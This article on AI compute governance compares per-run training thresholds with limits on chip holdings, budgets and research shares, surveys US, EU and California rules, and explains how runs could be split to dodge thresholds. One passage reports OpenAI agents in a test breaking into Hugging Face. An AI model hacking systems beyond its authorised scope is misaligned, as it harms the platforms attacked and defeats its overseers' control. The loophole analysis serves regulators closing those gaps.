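# Per-run training thresholds and limits on total compute holdings

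## What does each kind of limit restrict?

Compute limits are rules, proposed or in force, that restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting computing power, or "compute". They come in two main forms. One caps the computation used to train a single AI model. The other caps the chips that a company or country controls, or the total computation it performs with them. The two forms restrict different things, although both are expressed as a number of operations or chips and one can be mistaken for a stricter version of the other. The difference matters most for research, which consists mostly of small jobs and only occasionally includes a very large one.

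Regulators look to compute because the other inputs to AI are hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects. An owner can stop others from using them, and anyone with access can count them. Large clusters of chips use a lot of power and are hard to hide, and a few firms dominate key steps in chip production.

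The choice between per-run training thresholds and limits on total compute holdings has become more urgent as AI systems do more of the work of AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) read the letter as making three claims, the first being that these companies are close to fully automating AI research.

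### Training, experiments and progress

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly. A training run is one such job from start to finish. For a language model, it begins with pretraining on a huge body of text, after which the developer refines the model with further training. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Customers pay for inference, and AI companies also use it themselves, increasingly to run AI agents that do research.

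An experiment is a job that a developer runs to learn something. For example, a researcher who suspects that a new way of ordering the data will help might train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as the result of such experiments: researchers supply the ideas and code, the tests need compute to run, and neither input is much use without the other. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

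Successful experiments produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates a natural way to measure it with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It calculates from records of how its 2025 methods improved with scale that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to do as well, so the gain is a little over threefold. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, also uses a rate of threefold a year, taken from earlier work on the field as a whole, and Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold. Even at threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about a ninth of that in two years. Any fixed limit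 on the size of a training run therefore permits more capable models every year.

If AI systems do the research, progress may accelerate, because better algorithms make better AI researchers, which find better algorithms. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of this kind without additional hardware. In many models, whether it happens depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each round of improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next, and gradually slows if *r* is below 1.

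The obvious objection is that experiments need compute, which is not growing in this scenario. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this among the strongest objections but rejects it. A limit on total compute restricts research severely if experiments are the bottleneck, but much less if capable AI researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments.

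### Operations and operations per second

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, and a number of FLOP is an amount of work done. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a speed. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

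Nvidia's later H100 has a rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) FLOP/s and has become the standard for comparison. Analysts convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their speeds, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100.

No chip keeps up its rated speed for long. It waits for data, for other chips and for repairs. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that turns into useful work, and the calculations below assume 40 percent. The work that a set of chips can do is then:

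total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

### Four designs

A per-run threshold attaches a legal consequence to any training run above a stated number of FLOP. The consequence may be mild. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as a first filter. A developer whose run exceeds the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would guide the choice of precautions. The European Union's AI Act, which sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, works in much the same way.

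A per-run cap is the stricter form of per-run threshold, in which the law forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. The milder form, a duty to report, does not in itself stop any research, so the comparison with other limits is about caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes caps of this kind under a coalition led by the United States and China, which would check compliance by tracking chips. Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted another proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its "global" cap is a worldwide ban on developing any single AI system above a set amount of compute, so the world's total compute could keep growing under it.

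Lawmakers also have to define which computation counts as part of a run. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning, which retrains a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually added only about 1 percent more compute when they wrote, and partly because outside developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A recital of the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Barnett notes that developers are using more and more compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its successes shape its parameters. That makes counting only pretraining look riskier than it did in 2024.

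A holdings limit caps the chips, or total FLOP/s, that one actor owns or can use. Barnett's example is a limit of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which would let an actor have 5 H100s or 16 A100s. The limit applies regardless of what the chips are used for. As with training thresholds, exceeding it may only trigger a reporting requirement. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed as well as on large training runs.

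A period budget limits how many FLOP an actor may use across all its work in a fixed period. Barnett gives the example of 10²¹ FLOP a month, about what one H100 delivers at 40 percent utilization. A regulator might enforce it by rationing time on central cloud machines or by requiring counters inside the chips.

A budget and a holdings limit can allow the same amount of work over a year, but an actor can exploit them differently. It can keep a huge fleet of chips and use them in bursts under a budget, or get more work from the chips it has under a holdings limit. Raising utilization from 40 to 60 percent, for example, yields 50 percent more work. Some research also needs many chips but very few operations. Barnett estimates that developing ZeRO, a 2020 method for spreading training across many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s but a negligible number of FLOP, so a tight holdings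 limit would have hindered the work but a tight budget would not.

A research-compute limit restricts how much compute a company can use to make AI more capable, but not how much it has in total. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a 2026 post on the effects of cutting compute tenfold, counts experiments, automated research agents and final training runs as research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job and that outside auditors check the logs. They work through an example in which capability research is capped at 15 percent of compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes a similar restriction, but sets minimum shares for other uses. For example, a company would have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that it publishes,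 leaving at most 5 percent for everything else.

### The same chips under each limit

Suppose a company has a million H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40 percent utilization, they perform 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP every second and about 1.25 × 10²⁸ in a year.

Under a per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the company could still do about 125 runs of that size a year, each using the whole fleet for about three days. It could instead do 12.5 million experiments a year of 10²¹ FLOP each. Barnett estimates that training all the models for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which this fleet could do in a tenth of a second. The cap does not limit the number of runs. It also does not restrict the AI agents that plan the experiments and write the code, because running an agent is inference, not training.

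If a holdings limit of 10,000 H100s replaced the cap, the company would have 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 25 million seconds, or almost ten months. The run would use the whole fleet, leaving no compute for experiments, agents or customers. A holdings limit therefore also limits the size of a run, as long as something limits the run's duration. In three months, the company could reach only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

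A law could set the time limit, but progress in training methods will also discourage long runs. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then by the end of a ten-month run the newest methods need less than half the computation for the same result, so a developer has good reason not to commit its chips for that long.

The table compares the four designs for the company that began with a million H100s. The yearly budget in the third row equals the amount of computation 10,000 H100s can do in a year.

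| Limit | Most FLOP available for research in a year | Largest single run in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Holdings limit of 10,000 H100s | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, taking the full year |
| Period budget of 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, taking under four days |
| Research-compute limit of 15 percent | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

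A limit set as a share of a company's chips can still allow very large runs, and it rises whenever the company buys more hardware. In the last row, 15 percent of a million chips is 150,000 chips, enough for one run nineteen times the size that the per-run cap allows. A research-compute limit set as a fixed amount would not have this problem.

The levels here are arbitrary, so they don't show which kind of limit is stricter in general. A holdings limit of two million H100s would not constrain this company at all. A per-run cap of 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in three days, would prevent many experiments as well as the large runs.

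### Slowing research, and paying for it

Judged only by how much compute it restricts, a per-run cap looks like the weaker way to slow AI-driven research, since it leaves experiments and agents unrestricted. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if regulators delay training runs without slowing software progress, unused improvements will accumulate in a "software overhang". These improvements could produce a sudden jump in capabilities once regulators approve a run, or other actors could steal them in the meantime.

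Still, a per-run cap holds research back somewhat. Training runs produce the agents that do the research, so the cap limits how capable those agents can become, at least until better algorithms make up the difference. Some methods also give large gains only in large runs. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model on each piece of input, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers confined to small runs would gain little from such a method and might never notice how useful it is in larger ones.

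A holdings limit applies to experiments, agents and training runs together, but it also affects everyone who uses the company's products. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator that tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe without taking too much service from customers or delaying any capability too long. A plain holdings limit leaves that division to the company. Larsen and Dean's sample company devotes 64 percent of its compute to capability research and 19 percent to customers, and 7 percent sits idle. If a holdings limit took away a tenth of its chips, the company could give up the idle ones, serve customers a little less, and do as much research as before, so only a deep cut would be certain to reduce its research.

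A research-compute limit delays better models but leaves more computing capacity for customers. When Larsen and Dean cut their sample company's capability research to about 20 percent of its compute, the share for customers rises to 51 percent. Compliance is hard to inspect because somebody has to sort a company's jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not, and Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition of the difference.

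## Which rules use each kind of limit?

Per-run thresholds are the only kind of compute limit firmly established in law, and the laws that use them impose duties on large training runs but do not forbid them. Per-run caps exist only in proposals, such as draft treaties. Rules on total compute have been short-lived. The United States introduced a reporting duty for large clusters in 2023 and ceilings on chip exports to most countries in January 2025, but had abandoned both by mid-2025.

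### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. It places heavier duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, partly by attacking it to see how it fails.

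A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model based on factors such as its test results or number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model that is on the market, but nothing in the Act stops a company from training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP.

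President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies planning a run above the threshold had to report it to the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share their safety test results. The order gave officials no power to refuse permission. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

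California then adopted the order's number in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025. The statute, as given in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, so updates can take a model that starts at 9 × 10²⁵ over the threshold. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

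Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a frontier model. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, large developers must also disclose their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework and, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*, review it at least once a year. The state also collects reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. These summaries come closest to covering research, since internal use includes AI agents that write code and run experiments, but they do not limit how many agents a company runs.

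The threshold in SB 53 is harder to change than the European one. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Only the Legislature can act on these recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027.

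New York and Illinois have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This was deliberate, at least in California. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. An imprecise threshold is less of a problem in a law with that purpose than in a cap, because a developer whose harmless model is covered has to do some paperwork rather than cancel the training run.

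### Why legislators chose training compute

A developer needs to know whether a law applies before it spends the money, and training compute is one of the few properties of a model that it can work out in advance. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but well below California's. Later stages such as reinforcement learning make the estimate harder, but the developer can still allow for them.

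After the run, the developer can check the estimate against its records of how many chips it used, for how long and at what utilization, as can an auditor with access to those records. Capability tests, by contrast, need a model that is at least partly trained, and their results depend on how hard testers try to get good performance from it. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider such practical concerns in its yearly review, including whether developers can tell beforehand that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

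A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to what models can do. Researchers have found that, with a given method, a language model's errors fall predictably as its parameters, data and compute grow, and lower error has generally gone along with broader abilities. Training runs that use more compute also cost more. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million hours on an H100 at 40 percent utilization. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that run costs $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million. University laboratories and most start-ups therefore fall below both thresholds without needing an exemption.

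That will change as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models each threshold would catch by the end of 2028. Its 90 percent confidence interval is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. It also projects that the number of new models crossing each threshold will rise every year. A moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would catch a median of only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This keeps the regulator's workload stable, but it exempts models that are no less dangerous than the ones it covered a few years earlier.

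### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supported the American threshold but proposed a lower one in June 2026. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the US federal government, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to report on their risks at least every six months and give independent evaluators access to their most capable models. One of the four risks they would have to assess is automated research and development. The framework also offers lawmakers several ways to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

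The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that would meet both tests.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill, which leaked in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates thought this too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety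 bill after a safety backlash*).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the bill for covering too much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of an October post in which he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument of 30 November that compliance has fixed costs, which rich laboratories can absorb more easily than small developers, so a low threshold could protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. EconoTimes puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

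The objection is strong against a training threshold used alone, because on the cost estimate above, a start-up with a few tens of millions of dollars could train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It is much weaker against the June framework, under which the start-up would also need $500 million in AI revenue or a research budget of $1 billion. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the framework's proposals. If the bill keeps both tests, Sacks's "eventually" has to refer to start-ups that have grown into large companies.

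The table shows how three sets of rules apply to four hypothetical developers that each offer their largest model in Europe and California. The small developers have $50 million in revenue and research budgets well under $1 billion, and the large ones earn $5 billion from AI.

| Developer and largest model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties | None | None |
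| Large, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties | None | All duties |
| Small, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties | None |
| Large, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties | All duties | All duties |

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them much less, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Laboratories usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing them was a competitive disadvantage. According to the summary of his reasoning in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, so training compute is a weaker indicator of frontier capability than outsiders assume. McCandlish added that progress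 may speed up further as AI takes over more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs barely grow, and that regulators should therefore also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that McCandlish had confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes later training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as pretraining. The models therefore seem to fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53, which counts roughly the same computation. If the figure had covered only pretraining, the models might still have exceeded the threshold.

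"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above 10²⁶ FLOP and that several earlier Opus models are below it. If he is right, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under SB 53 and must keep its safety framework, but it need not publish the statutory report for the smaller models. A rival that reached similar capabilities without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP would have no obligations under SB 53. Nesov's guess would also resolve most of the disagreement with Sacks, since one company's largest model could take close to 10²⁷ FLOP while another model near the frontier took a tenth of that or less.

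In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish blamed reliance on the higher threshold, 10²⁶, for leaving the incident outside the rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

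Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds. But, as Sacks points out, Anthropic could meet these duties far more easily than a smaller competitor could.

Neither number will stay useful for long, since better algorithms let developers do more while staying under any fixed limit. Cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year, and one year if they improve tenfold. To account for this, the June framework calls for a yearly review by a government agency and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense over time.

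### Rules on total compute

Executive Order 14110 also contained the nearest thing the United States has had to a reporting rule for compute holdings. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster of that speed has about 100,000 H100s and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting training runs, in 29 days.

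But the rule applied to individual clusters rather than to a company's total compute. A cluster's machines had to be in a single data centre and connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A company with ten sites of 40,000 H100s each would have owned 400,000 chips and had no cluster to report. The government would have learned where someone could do a very large training run, but not how much research compute a company had.

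The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Department of Commerce issued in January 2025, went further and set ceilings. Its purpose was to control where advanced chips ended up. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries each had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 through 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the cap allowed about 50,000 of them.

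A country at its cap of 50,000 H100s could have performed about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap also had exceptions. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count toward the cap. Companies with approved security could import many more. For example, a large American cloud company could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one of these countries if it kept at least half in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the allied group.

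None of this limited how much computing power a company could have in total. An American company could buy as many chips as it liked at home, and building more there raised the number it could place abroad. The caps restricted what other countries could do with American chips but did not restrict research at American laboratories. The framework also set a per-run threshold by requiring a licence to export the parameters of an unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to most destinations.

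The framework never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would burden companies and harm relations with countries placed in its second tier.

The investor Greg Jensen proposes government supervision for any firm whose total holdings exceed 5 percent of the AI compute in the United States or in the world. At most 19 firms can each hold more than 5 percent of the same total, which limits how many the rule can cover. The threshold also needs no revision when chips get faster, unlike a fixed figure such as 10²⁰ FLOP/s. However, someone has to estimate the total, and a firm's status depends on how much compute everyone else buys. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, supervision would begin above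 one million. If the world's stock then doubled, the threshold would rise to two million, and a firm with 1.5 million would fall below it even if it had kept all its chips.

Supervision also would not limit how many chips the firm could add. But a 5 percent test would also cover a company that used all its chips for experiments and research agents. The test's accuracy would depend on how the law assigned rented and shared chips.

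### Regulating the company instead of the model

Jensen's test is one version of a more general idea, that the law should apply to the largest AI developers as organizations. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and say the trigger should be something like a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to a model's risk, in part because newer models gain a lot of ability by computing for longer when they answer. Many of the risks also come from what the company does, such as how it guards its secrets or uses unreleased models internally, and rules that apply to one model at a time are poorly suited to these risks.

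The argument is even stronger for automated research. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on experiments and research agents but keeps every training run below 10²⁵ FLOP. It may be improving algorithms faster than anyone else. A threshold on training runs would not distinguish it from a small start-up, but its research budget would. Anthropic's framework would not cover this company, because a developer has to meet both of the framework's tests.

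Company size can mislead as well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote before SB 53, expressed caution about general measures such as revenue or number of employees. Many big companies are only beginning to build AI models, while some leading developers have been young and small. Among measures of cost, the report favored compute, ideally combined with other measures. Spending on AI research distinguishes AI developers from other large companies, such as supermarket chains, better than revenue does. But it still misses a small company that reaches dangerous capabilities cheaply, and it requires accountants to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research.

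Lawmakers have mixed the two approaches. SB 53 uses compute to decide who is a frontier developer and revenue to decide who owes the heavier duties. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. Anthropic's June framework raised the revenue figure fivefold and kept the $1 billion figure for research.

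California's existing AI laws only require companies to describe their models and risks, but the state may soon limit some research directly. In November 2026 it published recommendations for strengthening those laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists among them a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. To enforce a cap, the state would first have to decide how to measure such research.

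## Can a large training run be split to stay under a threshold?

A developer can divide a large training run into parts that each stay below a per-run threshold. This avoids the threshold if it applies to each part separately, but not if it applies to all the computation used to produce the finished model. In the second case, a developer could still split a run and not report it, so enforcement would depend on whether a regulator noticed.

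Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this practice "compute structuring", after a similar one in banking. Banks must report large transactions to help the authorities catch money laundering and tax evasion, so people with something to hide break a large transaction into several small ones. The comparison is imperfect because small deposits always add up to a large sum, while separate training runs amount to one large run only if something passes between them. A rule against splitting runs therefore has to define what must pass between them for the runs to count as one.

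### One model built in five runs

When a training run ends, the developer can save the model's parameters and train them further later. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, saves it, and starts a second run of the same size from the saved parameters. After five such runs, the model has been trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although each run used less than a third of the threshold.

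To catch this, a rule has to count the compute already used to train a saved model toward any new run that starts from it. The total is then 9 × 10²⁵ after the third run and passes the threshold a third of the way through the fourth. If the threshold triggers a reporting duty, the developer reports at that point. If the threshold is a cap, the developer has to stop and can never train that model further.

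The EU counts compute this way. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model, from the start of the large pretraining run onwards, as work on the same model. A provider that expects to stay under the threshold must still monitor the total throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if it reaches the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Splitting would not help the five-run developer in the EU anyway, because each of its runs is three times the EU's threshold.

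California's SB 53 also counts later training, so it would cover the five-run model at 10²⁶ FLOP. Earlier American rules had more gaps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that President Biden's executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, did cover fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, but apparently only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶. On that reading, the bill would not have covered the five-run model at all, because only the first run would have counted as training and the other four would have been fine-tuning of a model outside the bill.

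Pistillo and Villalobos would count later training only if it comes to more than 15 percent of the original compute, in one round or several together. They want to spare the many small developers who adapt existing models. When they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. The figure of 15 percent comes from research on scaling. They treat a 2 percent fall in a model's error as the smallest improvement that clearly stands out from random variation. Error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the developer needs

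0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much compute, or 14.4 percent more.

The proposal covers the five-run model, because its second run alone doubles the original compute. The 15 percent exemption is riskier for reinforcement learning, where a little compute can improve a model a lot. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind looked at OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. The extra training likely took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48 percent. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think longer before it answers, but none of o1's extra training would count under the 15 percent rule.

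The runs might also belong to different companies. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. Suppose a different company carried out each of the five runs, and the law treats the model each one receives as the original. The second and third companies would become providers, because their runs add 100 and 50 percent to the compute already used. The fourth and fifth would not, because theirs add exactly a third and a quarter.

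If a company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff for modifying a model with systemic risk is instead a third of the EU's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fourth and fifth companies would each use about nine times that much.

These gaps matter little for the EU's purposes, since the first company already has duties. But a cap with the same rule would let a chain of companies train a model far past the limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. That would cover a chain of companies under contract, but not companies that continue training one another's published models. To be effective, a cap would have to count all the compute used to train a model's parameters, whichever companies did the training.

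### Work spread over several sites

A developer can also split the work among groups of chips that run at the same time. In data-parallel training, a standard method, each group holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. The groups regularly combine their updates so that the copies stay the same. They are usually in one place because they exchange so much data. If they were spread across data centres or customer accounts, the records for each site or account would cover only its own share of the work. Five sites that each perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce one model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

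In principle, a rule that applies to models can easily handle a split training run. It has to add up the compute from every job that contributed updates to the same parameters, wherever the job ran. If several organisations build a model together, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, which makes the coordinator responsible for the total.

Rules about data centres or customers are easier to get around. SB 1047 would have required data centres to check a customer's identity only if the customer used enough compute to train a covered model. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objected that developers could see from such a rule how to avoid it, by dividing a run among a few facilities and staying below the threshold at each.

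What to add up is less obvious when the sites train separate models and the developer combines them only at the end, for example by averaging their parameters or making each model one part of a larger mixture of experts. Suppose the developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. A study for the Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP.

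They reason that combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could use the rule to hide compute, and say regulators might have to reconsider it if that happens. This reasoning may suit a law that uses compute as a proxy for a model's abilities, but it would be a bad basis for a cap on compute, because nine-tenths of the computation in this example would not count.

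When variants of the same base model are merged, Erben and colleagues add up the compute used to train each variant but count the base once. If five variants each add 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a base of 2 × 10²⁵, the merged model's total is 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the base again for every variant would give 1.25 × 10²⁶, which is more than the developer used.

### Teachers and synthetic data

A developer can also reuse an old model without keeping any of its parameters. In distillation, the developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an older and usually larger one, the teacher. A full count of the compute includes training the teacher, running it to produce the outputs, and training the student. According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the student's training.

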